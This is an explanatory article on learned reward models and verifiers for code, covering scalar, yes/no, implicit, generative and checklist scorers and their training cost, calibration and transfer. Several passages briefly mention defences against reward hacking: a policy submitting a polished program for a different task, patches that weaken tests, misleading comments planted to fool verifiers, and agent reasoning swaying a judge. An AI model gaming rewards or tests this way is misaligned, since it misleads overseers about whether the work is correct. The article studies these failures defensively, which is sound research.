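# Reward models and learned verifiers for code: cost, calibration and transfer across languages and libraries

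## How programs are judged correct, and where learned scorers come in

A learned scorer is a neural network that reads a program and estimates whether it is correct, without running it. Researchers also call these networks reward models, verifiers, critics or rankers, depending on their use. The alternative is an external verifier, a tool such as a test runner, compiler or proof checker that is separate from the model and checks programs by a fixed rule.

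Both kinds of judge matter more now that language models write so much code. A model can easily produce a hundred different programs for one task, so there has to be a way to tell which of them work. The Qwen Team at Alibaba (2026) argues in *The Verification Horizon* that, contrary to the old rule of thumb, today's coding agents make it easier to write a plausible solution than to check it reliably.

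### One task and two programs

Every judgement of correctness starts from a specification, which is a statement in words, tests or logic of what a program must do. For example, a specification in words might say that, given a non-empty sorted list, the program must return the index of the middle element, or the lower of the two middle indices if the list has an even number of elements. Python indices start at 0, so the correct answer is 1 for a list of three or four elements.

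Two candidates, that is, programs produced for the task and waiting for a verdict, might look like this (the sign `//` divides and rounds down):

```python
def middle(a):                  # correct
    return (len(a) - 1) // 2

def middle(a):                  # near-miss
    return len(a) // 2
```

The second is a near-miss program, meaning a wrong program that differs only slightly from a correct one. The two return the same result for every list of odd length and different results for every list of even length. For `[2, 4, 6, 8]`, the first returns 1 and the second returns 2.

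Now suppose the task comes with three tests:

```python
assert middle([7]) == 0
assert middle([1, 4, 9]) == 1
assert middle([2, 3, 5, 8, 13]) == 2
```

A test runner executes a candidate on only these three lists and compares the results with the expected ones, so its verdict depends on which lists were chosen and whether the expected answers are right. All three lists have odd length, so both programs pass, and the near-miss becomes a false positive, a wrong program that the judge accepts. A fourth test on `[2, 4, 6, 8]` would catch it if the expected answer were 1. If the expected answer were mistakenly given as 2, the correct program would fail, which is a false negative. The Qwen Team found similar faults in tests from real projects. Some tests had nothing to do with the stated task, and others hard-coded a typo as the expected output.

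A proof checker covers every permitted input at once, but it needs the specification in logic. In a list of length *n*, a returned index *m* has *m* elements before it and *n* − 1 − *m* after it, and the specification requires the second number minus the first to be 0 or 1. The correct program meets this for every *n* from 1 upwards. The near-miss gives −1 whenever *n* is even, so no valid proof for it exists. Writing the formal specification and the proof takes a good deal of work. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 161 problems in which a model must write both in the proof language Lean, and all the systems tested struggled to complete the whole task.

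A learned scorer receives only the text of the program and the sentence describing the task, and returns a number. It might give the correct program 0.94 and the near-miss 0.91 (invented figures). It neither runs the program nor proves it correct, so it has to infer from a few characters that a missing `- 1` breaks the program on every list of even length. If the user accepts any score above 0.9, the near-miss passes here too.

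### What people use a judge for

The simplest use of a learned scorer is to select among candidate programs. In best-of-N, the code-writing model (called the policy in the literature) generates N candidates, and the scorer keeps the one with the highest score. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (Orlanski et al., 2025) describes this generate-then-rank procedure as the dominant way to improve code by spending more computation after training. OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* reports a typical result. With one attempt per task, the OpenHands coding agent solved 60.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked issues from real Python projects. With five attempts and a learned critic to choose among them, it solved 66.4%. Only the order of the scores matters for selection. A scorer that gives 0.94 to the correct `middle` and 0.91 to the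 near-miss chooses correctly, even if 0.91 is a misleading score for an incorrect program.

The second use is training. In reinforcement learning from test results, the policy receives a task and writes several candidates. A test runner executes each one in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage, and awards 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise. In a common version, the training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average and adjusts the policy to make above-average candidates more likely and below-average ones less likely. This process repeats over thousands of tasks. A learned scorer can replace the test runner, usually giving a graded score instead of 1 or 0.

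Errors do more harm in training than in selection. A false positive in best-of-N gives the user one bad program. In reinforcement learning, as the Qwen Team explains, false positives reinforce incorrect behaviour and false negatives penalise correct behaviour. With the three tests above, `len(a) // 2` would earn the same reward as the correct program, so training would not steer the policy away from it.

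A score can also tell a person how far to trust a program, which is useful because users often struggle to spot errors in generated code, according to literature cited in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025). The person may have only one program and nothing to compare it with, so the score must be meaningful on its own as well as rank programs correctly. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, give the example of a scorer whose 0.9 corresponds to only a 60% chance that the program is correct. Such a scorer is badly calibrated, meaning that its scores, read as probabilities, do not match the share of programs that are correct.

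### From school mathematics to whole repositories

The basic method comes from work on arithmetic. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI used 8,500 school-level problems. They trained one model to write solutions, drew 100 solutions for each training problem, and labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. On new problems, the system wrote 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score. This improved results about as much as using a model 30 times the size. However, some solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning and were still labelled correct in the training data. Results also began to get worse when the smaller of the paper's two verifiers chose from more than about 400 solutions, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed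 to the growing risk of finding a solution that the verifier wrongly scores highly.

For programs, the labels can come from running the code. In *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers*, Inala, Wang and colleagues (2022) sampled 100 programs per task, ran them on tests, and trained a model called CodeRanker to predict the outcome, including the type of error, from the text. They needed tests only to build the training data. They wanted a tool that could judge programs without running them because users seldom supply tests, half-finished projects often do not run, and unknown code may delete files.

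On validation problems that OpenAI's Codex model was known to solve at least once in 100 tries, CodeRanker raised the share solved with a single program from 26% to 39.6%. On the test problems, the share rose only from 3.8% to 4.5%. Codex could solve about 24% of the test problems given 100 tries, so the ranker failed to pick a correct program for most of the problems where Codex could produce one.

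*LEVER* (Ni, Iyer and colleagues, 2023) returned to using execution, with a learned verifier that reads the task, the program and the result of running it. The verifier can detect, for instance, that a database query returned a name when the question asked for a number. With Codex, it beat a strong baseline by 4.6 to 10.9 percentage points on four benchmarks. The baseline discarded programs that crashed and chose the most likely of the rest. Ni and colleagues found the execution results crucial to the gain. They also note that "verifying" in this line of work means estimating whether a program does what its author intended, not formally proving it.

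From late 2024, the code being judged grew from a single function to a repository, the full set of files in a software project. An agent now reads an issue report, searches the files, runs commands and submits a patch, a set of edits to the existing code. The record of these steps is called a trajectory. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, trained a scorer on 2,636 trajectories, half of them successful. Using it to choose the best of 16 attempts raised their agent's result on SWE-bench Verified from 20.6% to 32.0%. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct for 42.8% of the tasks, so the scorer achieved roughly half of the possible gain.

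Around the same time, the cloud company Nebius trained a critic that could rate single steps as well as whole attempts. Its *Leveraging training and search for better software engineering agents* reports 40.6% on the same benchmark. The published version, *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), reports 40.8%, double the underlying model's average success rate. By then, learned scorers and tests were about equally good at selecting attempts in at least one direct comparison. In *R2E-Gym* (2025), a judge that ran tests levelled off at 43.7% and a learned one at 42.8%. Absolute scores have risen considerably since then. Shum and colleagues used their scorer to lift a stronger model from 67.0% to 74.6%.

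### Why interest returned in 2025 and 2026

These results did not make learned scorers standard. Orlanski and colleagues note that several prominent projects dropped neural reward models wherever reliable test suites existed. However, such suites are not always available.

Good tests are scarce. Pan and colleagues collected 64,689 tasks from 358 Python repositories, but the tasks came without a working environment to run them in. They concentrated on 11 repositories and produced 2,438 runnable tasks, which took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time. Models can write far more tests, but the quality is lower. In *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on 24,000 vetted contest problems averaged 37.0% over four benchmarks, compared with 33.5% for the same model trained on problems and tests from a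 much larger synthetic collection.

Some code is also hard to run on its own. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) point out in *Themis* that code without external dependencies is very rare in practice, so a policy trained only on such code learns from an unrepresentative sample. They add that requiring code to be free of dependencies excludes most code in languages such as Rust, Go and Swift, which compile whole modules at a time. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *Dockerless* that private, enterprise and legacy projects often lack a reproducible environment or a thorough test suite.

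The third reason is that pass/fail rewards are sparse. If all the candidates for a hard task fail, every reward is 0, no candidate stands above the average, and the policy learns nothing. The problem is worse for long tasks, where a single reward at the end may give too little guidance (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026, *Aletheia*). Graded scores might help. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a language model rated patches against a checklist that another model had written after exploring the repository. Patches that passed the tests mostly scored between 0.85 and 1.0. Failing patches spread over a wide range, often around 0.4 to 0.5, which Raghavendra and colleagues take as a sign of partial progress. That is plausible, but test results alone cannot confirm that a failing patch with a score of 0.5 is closer to correct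 than one with 0.3.

The training results from *Dockerless* show the appeal of scoring patches without running the project. Its scorer reads the issue, the candidate patch and a known correct patch, then searches the repository for evidence. Reinforcement learning on its scores brought a 9-billion-parameter model to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, against 62.4% with real tests. Both runs started from 60.6%, and gains this small leave little room for a difference between the two rewards to appear. The scorer also needs the known correct patch, which is available for old issues but not for new ones.

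*CodeMidas* (2026) describes a system that synthesises tests at scale and trains on them without a learned scorer. The Qwen Team builds runnable tasks automatically from past code changes on GitHub, and keeps a test script only if it fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. Others take the reward from formal tools, as in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026). As these methods cover more code, less is left that only a learned scorer can judge.

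### Cost, calibration and transfer

The first of three common objections to learned scorers is their cost. Venkatkrishna and colleagues attribute the slow adoption of scorers that reason before they answer to the prohibitive expense of training them with the full reinforcement-learning recipe. Running a scorer can still be fast. Orlanski and colleagues found that scorers that rate a program in a single pass ran 8.6 times as fast as full test suites, and Zhu and colleagues report a tenfold reduction in waiting time compared with selection by generated tests.

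The second criticism is that the scores are badly calibrated. Paul and colleagues cite earlier findings that general-purpose language models are poorly calibrated judges of code without a reference solution. Poor calibration is a serious problem for someone deciding whether to accept a single candidate, though it hardly matters for picking the best of five.

The third is poor transfer. Most early scorers were trained on self-contained Python, where tests already work best, and Paul and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that predict the result of running code did noticeably worse on less common programming languages. In their own experiments, however, scorers trained on varied examples transferred well between languages. Transfer to unfamiliar libraries and repositories is a separate problem, because a scorer may handle a language well and still be unable to predict what a particular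 function in a private codebase returns.

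## How a learned scorer turns code into a score

Most learned scorers start as ordinary language models. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and condenses them into a long list of numbers called the hidden representation. Its last layer then turns that list into a probability for every possible next token. Scorers differ in what input they give the model and how they get a score from it.

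### One number per program

A scalar reward model takes in the task and one finished program and returns a single number in one pass. To build one, developers replace the last layer with a linear head, which is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden representation. The score is the weighted sum of those numbers. Real representations have thousands of entries, but suppose there are only three, with weights 0.5, 1.0 and 0.7. If the correct `middle` program gives the representation (1.4, −0.1, 2.0) and the near-miss gives (1.2, −0.5, 2.0), their scores are 2.0 and 1.5.

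The training data contain no target scores, only pairs of programs for the same task, with a label for the better one. For their scorer CodeScaler, Zhu and colleagues collected the attempts that a policy made during reinforcement learning. They paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one. Training then relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It converts the difference between two scores into the probability that the first program is the better one, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

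```
loss = -ln sigmoid(r_correct - r_wrong)
sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))
```

For scores of 2.0 and 1.5, the difference is 0.5, the probability is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 0.97. Each training step adjusts the model to lower the loss, and the gradient on a pair's scores is proportional to one minus the probability, which is 0.38 for scores of 2.0 and 1.5. CodeScaler gave correct programs an average score of 10.94 and incorrect ones 3.77. For a pair with those scores, one minus the probability is less than 0.001. Pairs whose scores are close together or in the wrong order therefore have the most effect on training.

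This makes wrong labels harmful. If a faulty program is labelled "correct" and the scorer rightly puts it far below its partner, the push is in the wrong direction and close to its maximum of 1. Zhu and colleagues tried a looser rule that counted programs passing more than 70% of the tests as correct. Using the resulting scorer to choose the best of eight programs solved 42.4% of problems on average, compared with 42.9% under the strict rule. The drop is small but in the expected direction.

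The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same task. Adding 10 to both scores, for example, turns 2.0 and 1.5 into 12.0 and 11.5 but leaves the loss at 0.47. In general, if *b* is any number that depends on the task alone, then (*r*₁ + *b*) − (*r*₂ + *b*) = *r*₁ − *r*₂. The loss therefore allows a wrong program for one task to score 11.5 while a correct program for another scores 2.0. This doesn't affect best-of-N selection, which compares only candidates for the same task, but a fixed score threshold used across tasks can accept the wrong program and reject the correct one.

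The loss also doesn't fix the spread of the scores. Once all the pairs are in the right order, doubling every score lowers the loss further, from 0.47 to 0.31 for the pair above, so the spread depends partly on how long training runs. Paul and colleagues trained a separate scorer for each of five code qualities and merged the weights into one network. The merged scorer rated the better program higher in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 87.9% for a single model trained on all five qualities together. They say the likely reason is that the separate models' scores were on very different scales.

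### Additions that steady a scalar score

Paul and colleagues add two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss for Themis-RM, their family of scorers with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters:

```
loss = -ln sigmoid(r_better - r_worse)
       - λ · ln p(better program | task)
       + μ · (r_better + r_worse)²
```

The term with μ penalises pairs whose scores add up to something far from zero. The squared sum is 12.25 for scores of 2.0 and 1.5, and 552.25 for 12.0 and 11.5. With μ at 0.01 (an invented value), the penalties would be 0.12 and 5.5, so adding a large constant to both scores now increases the loss. (The paper's formula has a minus sign here, which would reward large sums. The stated purpose of the term requires a plus.) The penalty does not limit the gap between two scores, since 50 and −50 add up to zero. μ also has to stay small, because accuracy fell when Paul and colleagues raised it to 0.1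 or 0.5.

The term with λ also trains the network to predict the text of the better program, to stop its hidden representation from drifting towards shortcuts that happen to separate the training pairs. Without the two terms, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 89.8% to 87.2%.

Themis-RM also needs a criterion to score against. Its training pairs cover correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security, and a change that makes a program faster may make it harder to read. Paul and colleagues therefore put a description of the criterion before the task. In training, 65% of the examples named one criterion, 20% listed all five and 15% named none. A model trained without these descriptions was 1.9 points less accurate overall and 1.2 points less accurate on correctness. Most of the benefit came from naming a single criterion during scoring. When all five were listed,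 the model trained with descriptions reached 88.2%, barely above the 87.9% of the model trained without them.

A policy under training might learn to submit a well-written program that solves a different problem, and a scorer might wrongly rate it highly. To guard against this, Zhu and colleagues added pairs to CodeScaler's training data in which the worse program was a solution to a different task. For example, a correct `middle` function would be the worse program when the task is to return the largest element. These pairs made up roughly 30% of the samples. Both programs in each pair are still scored for the same task, so these pairs do not remove the free constant.

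The second safeguard is a syntax check. During reinforcement learning, software extracts the code from the policy's response and tries to parse it. If the response contains several blocks of code, or the code does not parse, the reward is 0. This check does not catch logic errors such as the one in the near-miss `middle`, which parses correctly.

A reward of 0 penalizes invalid programs only if valid ones score higher, and raw scores can be negative. Zhu and colleagues therefore pass the score *z* of each valid program through the softplus function, ln(1 + e^*z*), which is always positive. A raw score of −2 becomes 0.13, 0 becomes 0.69, and 10.94 stays at 10.94 to two decimal places. Softplus preserves the order of the programs but squeezes low scores together. The result is not a probability, because it has no upper limit. CodeScaler uses the raw scores for best-of-N selection.

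### A yes or no on a whole attempt

SWE-RM, a scorer by Shum and colleagues, keeps the language model's last layer. Its input is the agent's whole trajectory, including command output, followed by the final patch. The prompt ends with a question about whether the assistant resolved the user's request, and the model must output a single token, YES or NO. The training labels come from tests that fail on the old code and should pass after a successful repair. Training raises the probability of the correct token, as in ordinary next-token training.

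The written answer alone would give only two possible scores, so SWE-RM uses the probabilities behind it. If *l*_yes and *l*_no are the logarithms of the two probabilities, the score is

```
score = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))
```

Suppose the model gives YES a probability of 0.60 and NO 0.15, with the remaining 0.25 spread over other tokens. Then the log-probabilities *l*_yes and *l*_no are −0.51 and −1.90, and the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.8. Applying the sigmoid function to *l*_yes − *l*_no gives the same number. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same formula, but to compare two programs instead of two answers about one attempt.

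This removes the free constant because each attempt has its own label, so raising all the scores for a task lowers the loss on successful attempts and increases it on failed ones. In the example, the loss is 0.51 if the patch works and 1.90 if it does not. Scores from different tasks therefore share a scale by design, but that does not guarantee that 80% of the attempts scored 0.8 are correct.

SWE-RM is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. It can take in 256,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for most earlier scorers of this kind. A trajectory that doesn't fit within the limit gets no score and can't be selected. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, Shum and colleagues could score only 12.5% of the trajectories, and choosing among 32 attempts per task solved 67.4% of SWE-bench Verified. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, every trajectory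 fit, and the share of tasks solved rose to 74.4%.

Whether a scorer should see the agent's trajectory is debatable. SWE-RM runs no code itself, but the trajectory it reads may include output from tests the agent ran, which is useful evidence. The trajectory also contains the agent's own account of its work. Raghavendra and colleagues show their judges only the issue and the patch, citing earlier evidence that an agent's written reasoning can unduly sway a verifier.

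### Scores from the probability of the program itself

A language model can also serve as a scorer with no head and no question. Such an implicit reward model compares how probable the program is under the trained model with how probable it was under the model before training:

```
score = β · ln( p_trained(program | task) / p_original(program | task) )
```

If β is 0.1 and training raises a program's log-probability from −46 to −40, making the program about 400 times as likely, its score is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. An explicit reward model instead computes its score with a linear head. Both kinds of model can use the same starting model, pairs and Bradley-Terry loss.

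Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, investigated why implicit reward models usually rank responses less accurately than explicit ones. They worked out how one training step on a pair of responses changes the score of a response outside the training data, holding the hidden representations fixed to simplify the algebra. For an explicit model, the change depends only on whether the new response's representation is more like that of the better or the worse response in the pair. Representations tend to reflect meaning, so a response with the same meaning as the better one but different wording also gains.

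For an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share. Probabilities at each position must add up to 1, so raising one token's probability lowers the total probability of the others. In Python, `(len(a) - 1) // 2` and `(len(a) - 1) >> 1` give the same result for any non-empty list. Training an implicit model to prefer the first could still lower the score of the second, because raising the probability of `//` can lower that of `>>`.

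In a simple experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

Results were more mixed in larger experiments with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. After training on general chat data, explicit models scored 75.2% on new examples of the same kind, and implicit models scored 64.6%. On paraphrased or translated responses, the scores were 66.5% and 60.2%. On mathematics and code, however, implicit models did better, with 72.0% against 62.1%. The advantage of an explicit head therefore held when responses were reworded but did not extend to every new subject. None of these models was trained mainly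 on code, so the evidence for code scorers is indirect.

Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of model to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model reached 99.3% accuracy on new networks, although it could not produce a correct route itself.

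SWE-RM scores a patch using the token probabilities of a verdict on it, whereas an implicit model would use the token probabilities of the patch itself. Razin and colleagues found that scorers using the probability of "Yes" behave like explicit models in the respects they studied.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. In the Aletheia experiments, Venkatkrishna and colleagues gave the verifier a programming problem and two to five candidate solutions, exactly one of which passed all the tests. After reasoning about them, it had to give the number of the best one.

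The verifier learns through the same kind of reinforcement learning used to train a policy, which here compares the rewards of 16 responses to the same problem. A response gets 1 for naming the correct candidate, 0 for naming another and −1 for breaking the required format. The reward depends only on the final choice, so a response that reaches the correct candidate through faulty reasoning still gets 1.

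The benefit of longer reasoning depended on model size. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over four test sets. Guessing would give 32%.

| Reasoning limit in training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 37.8 | 51.3 | 62.7 |
| 8,192 tokens | 42.6 | 56.8 | 68.9 |
| 16,384 tokens | 44.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 |

The best 14-billion-parameter verifier chose correctly 88.0% of the time on problems like those in its training data. Its accuracy fell to 66.8% when the wrong candidates passed 70% to 90% of the tests.

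Venkatkrishna and colleagues also tried two simpler training objectives. The first used only correct responses, and the resulting models scored about 12.6 points below the full method at every size. The second used a fixed collection of better and worse responses instead of fresh ones. Its models scored 6.7 points below the full method at 14 billion parameters and failed at 1.5 billion, where only 43% of responses contained a readable verdict.

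A verifier of this kind scores a program only by comparing it with others. To rank five candidates, Venkatkrishna and colleagues had it judge all ten possible pairs and counted each program's wins. The counts only rank programs within that group, so one program could win every comparison even if all five were wrong.

Asking the model to write a grade for each program separately avoids this, but Paul and colleagues found such grades too coarse to separate close candidates. A judge marking out of 5 must give at least two of any six programs the same mark. On their benchmark, R3, a reasoning scorer built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, picked the better program in only 43.2% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so many of its failures were probably ties counted as errors. A general-purpose scalar model built on the same base reached 80.0%. Themis-RM scored higher still, but its training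 data and the benchmark come partly from the same collection process, so comparing R3 with the general-purpose scalar model is fairer.

### Checklists written from the repository

A written judgement can give a finer-grained score if it consists of many small decisions. Raghavendra and colleagues' agent explores the repository and then writes a checklist. Its criteria cover how much code the patch changes, whether it does what the issue asks, whether it avoids cheating such as weakening the tests, and whether it is likely to run properly. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. A second language model marks each one as met (1) or not met (0), and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

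Suppose a checklist has four criteria with weights 3, 3, 2 and 1. A patch that fails one of the criteria with weight 3 scores 6/9, or 0.67. In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote longer checklists, averaging more than 20 criteria per issue. A total weight of 40 would allow up to 41 different scores. The individual decisions were also stable. When GPT-5 marked 100 of Sonnet's criteria five times each, its verdict varied on only 2.

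Exploring the repository makes the criteria more specific. For one issue, a checklist written from the issue text alone included a check that the patch targeted the code for relational operators. After reading the files, the agent named the method that the patch should add and the class it belonged in. Without repository access, choosing among 16 patches solved fewer issues, with the share falling by 4.0 percentage points for one policy and 1.4 for another. Criteria can also be too specific and penalise a valid fix that takes a different approach. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 review cases in which a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7. It judged 54% of the failed criteria to be useful objections, such as a missed edge case, and 46% to be of little use.

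Selecting among Qwen3-32B's patches with the checklists solved 40.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 37.1% when GPT-5 directly scored each patch between 0 and 1, and 22.6% when patches were picked at random. This seems to conflict with Paul and colleagues, who found that generative scorers did even worse when they proposed their own criteria. A difference in settings may explain this, since here a strong agent writes one checklist for each issue from the repository, and every candidate patch is scored on the same criteria.

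Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Qwen3-32B to write checklists and another to answer yes or no about a patch. The checklist version selected better patches, but the yes/no scorer was trained on only 4,696 examples. Shum and colleagues found that yes/no scorers trained on fewer than about 5,000 examples can get worse as the number of candidates grows, so the comparison probably understates what a well-trained yes/no scorer can do.

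## What learned scorers cost to train and to run

Training a learned scorer takes programming tasks, candidate programs, a label for each candidate, and GPU time. Papers tend to report the GPU time most clearly, but it can cost much less than producing the labelled programs.

### Where the training data comes from

To train SWE-RM, the scorer that reads an agent's whole trajectory, Shum and colleagues took tasks from four public collections of repository issues with working test environments. Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of Qwen3-Coder attempted the tasks, with up to 100 rounds of actions per attempt, and produced more than 400,000 trajectories. Only about 100,000, from roughly 170 repositories, were usable for training, because many of the others had failed, stopped early or contained invalid tool calls.

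Training on the usable trajectories took about 20 hours on four servers with H100 GPUs. If each server held eight GPUs, as is usual, the run used about 640 GPU-hours. At the $10.60 an hour that Venkatkrishna and colleagues assume for the newer H200 GPU, it would cost about $6,800. The trajectories probably cost more. Even at an assumed ten cents each, 400,000 of them would cost $40,000.

Best-of-N selection among 32 attempts improved until the training set reached about 25,000 trajectories and gained little after that, so a smaller collection would have been enough for this use. The larger set did separate successful from failed attempts more clearly and gave better calibrated scores. Training generally worked best with two successful attempts for every failed one, but Shum and colleagues had too few successes to try a higher ratio.

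SWE-RM can score a patch without a test environment, but its training tasks needed one to supply the labels. The same is true of most scorers for contest problems. Orlanski and colleagues generated and ran 128 programs per problem, then trained on at most six pairs of a correct and an incorrect program from each of about 12,000 Python problems. Those problems alone account for about 1.5 million programs. For almost two thirds of the contest problems in their training set, none of the 128 programs passed, so those problems yielded no pairs. The training itself fit on a single GPU with 48 GB of memory.

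A team can save most of this expense by reusing programs it generated for another purpose. For CodeScaler, Zhu and colleagues reused programs from a reinforcement-learning run on 24,000 contest problems, which lasted 250 steps with eight programs per problem. At their standard batch size of 128 problems, that makes about 256,000 programs, all of which the run had to test anyway to reward the policy. They discarded the first 100 steps and formed 52,574 pairs from the rest. A team that already trains policies this way gets its candidates and labels without extra generation or testing, while any other team has to do the whole run first. CodeScaler also started from Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing general-purpose reward model, so part of its training was already done.

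Using cheaper tests to label the training data produced a worse scorer. Zhu and colleagues repeated the procedure with KodCode, a collection with tests written by a language model, and then trained a policy with each scorer. The policy trained with the KodCode scorer solved 11.6% of a set of Codeforces problems, compared with 16.0% for the one trained with the original scorer. The differences were smaller on two other sets of contest problems, at 2.6 and 0.7 percentage points.

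Paul and colleagues avoided running code for some of Themis-RM's training pairs by taking them from commits, the recorded changes in public software projects. A commit supplies an earlier and a later version of the same code and a message describing the change, so it can yield a pair without a test environment. This also works for languages and projects whose code is hard to run. But a commit message is weaker evidence than a test result, since a change described as a bug fix may leave the bug in place or introduce another.

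### What reasoning adds to the training bill

Generative verifiers need much more GPU compute. The Aletheia experiments measured how much of that compute a developer can avoid. Venkatkrishna and colleagues started with 4,903 contest problems that had reliable tests, had language models write solutions in Python, C++ and Java, and ran the solutions to see which were correct. They made 50,000 training examples from the results. Every training recipe ran for 781 updates on eight H200 GPUs.

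The costs in the table are their reported cost per update multiplied by 781. The percentages show how often the verifier picked the correct candidate, averaged over four test sets. Guessing would give 32%.

| Training recipe | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reinforcement learning, long reasoning | $6,100, 44.4% | $11,800, 65.1% | $28,900, 80.5% |
| Fresh responses only every fourth update | $3,400, 39.0% | $7,500, 55.5% | $24,300, 75.3% |
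| Correct responses only | $3,300, 32.3% | $5,400, 52.7% | $10,100, 67.2% |
| Fixed collection of responses | $4,600, 21.1% | $5,000, 55.9% | $5,500, 73.9% |
| Short reasoning | $500, 35.4% | $1,600, 50.1% | $7,400, 54.3% |

The dollar amounts assume a price of $10.60 per GPU-hour and exclude the cost of generating and running the candidate programs. The ratios between the amounts do not depend on the hourly price.

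The full recipe is expensive because the verifier must generate new responses, some more than 16,000 tokens long, before each update. The offline recipe, in the fourth row, avoids this by collecting the responses in advance. Venkatkrishna and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each training example from models of different sizes and checked which ones named the correct candidate. The table includes the cost of this collection, which is largely fixed, so the total rises little between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters.

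Training the 14-billion-parameter verifier with the offline recipe cost 5.2 times less than with the full recipe. The resulting verifier also outperformed the 7-billion-parameter one trained with the full recipe, at less than half the price. A developer with $6,000 to spend on training would therefore do better with a large model and the offline recipe than with a small model and the full one. However, the larger model costs more to run, so this advice suits a verifier that will be used only moderately.

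The cheap offline recipe lost accuracy on some test sets but not others. When the wrong candidates passed 70% to 90% of their tests, the two verifiers were nearly tied, with the offline one right 67.6% of the time and the full one 66.8%. When stronger models had written the candidates, the offline verifier was right 74.4% of the time and the full one 83.7%. When Venkatkrishna and colleagues had added misleading comments and similar distractions to the code, the figures were 71.1% and 83.7%. The extra $23,000 for the full recipe therefore buys robustness to unfamiliar or manipulated programs.

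Extra computation at inference did not make up for using less in training. Venkatkrishna and colleagues had each verifier judge the same candidates several times and took the most frequent verdict. The result of eight verdicts from a verifier trained only on correct responses was less accurate than a single verdict from one trained with the full recipe.

They also tested 21 verifiers on a more practical task, choosing among 16 programs for each of 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. Choosing at random solved 15.6% of the problems, and running the real tests solved 26.2%. The verifiers solved between 16.6% and 24.8%, so the best achieved almost nine tenths of the gain from running the tests, while training the worst gained only one percentage point over random choice.

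### Running a scorer instead of the tests

The cost of running a trained scorer depends mainly on its size and the length of the code. The cost of running a test suite depends on the number of tests and what the program does. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, first posted in June 2025 and revised in February 2026, compares the two on machines that cost about the same to rent. The scorers had 500 million and 1.5 billion parameters and ran on one GPU. The tests for the contest problems ran on a machine with 64 processor cores.

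A 7-billion-parameter policy generated 128 programs per problem. Orlanski and colleagues then measured speed in programs per second, and accuracy as best-of-64, the probability that the top-ranked program among 64 randomly drawn ones is correct. They also tested staged verification, which runs either one test or ten, discards every program that fails any of them, and then ranks the survivors with the scorer. As a baseline without a scorer, they standardised the programs' layout and ranked the survivors by how often the same text occurred among the candidates. The table gives the results for the contest problems in CodeContests.

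| Method | Best-of-64 | Programs per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full test suite | 20.7% | 3.0 |
| 500-million scorer alone | 5.3% | 52.5 |
| 1.5-billion scorer alone | 6.3% | 22.5 |
| 1 test, then most common program | 15.7% | 131.7 |
| 1 test, then 500-million scorer | 15.8% | 69.5 |
| 1 test, then 1.5-billion scorer | 16.9% | 58.4 |
| 10 tests, then most common program | 17.1% | 120.9 |
| 10 tests, then 500-million scorer | 17.5% | 73.2 |
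| 10 tests, then 1.5-billion scorer | 18.1% | 65.8 |

The larger scorer was more than seven times as fast as the full test suite, but it found a correct program less than a third as often. A single test with no scorer found a correct program far more often than the scorer did and was almost six times as fast. On two sets of short Python exercises, a single test also beat the 1.5-billion-parameter scorer alone in best-of-64 selection, by 87.6% to 81.4% on HumanEval and by 76.1% to 69.7% on MBPP. On HumanEval, even picking the most common program without running anything gave 84.2%.

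The ten-test filter makes scoring faster and more accurate. On CodeContests it removed 90% to 97% of the programs, leaving few to score. It also removed wrong programs that the scorer had ranked highly, which often contained a slip of one or two characters. On the easier exercises, where most programs pass, the filter removed far fewer programs and saved less scoring time. Filters that checked only syntax or coding style removed 1% to 3% of the programs and had little effect, since the scorer already ranked most programs with syntax errors near the bottom.

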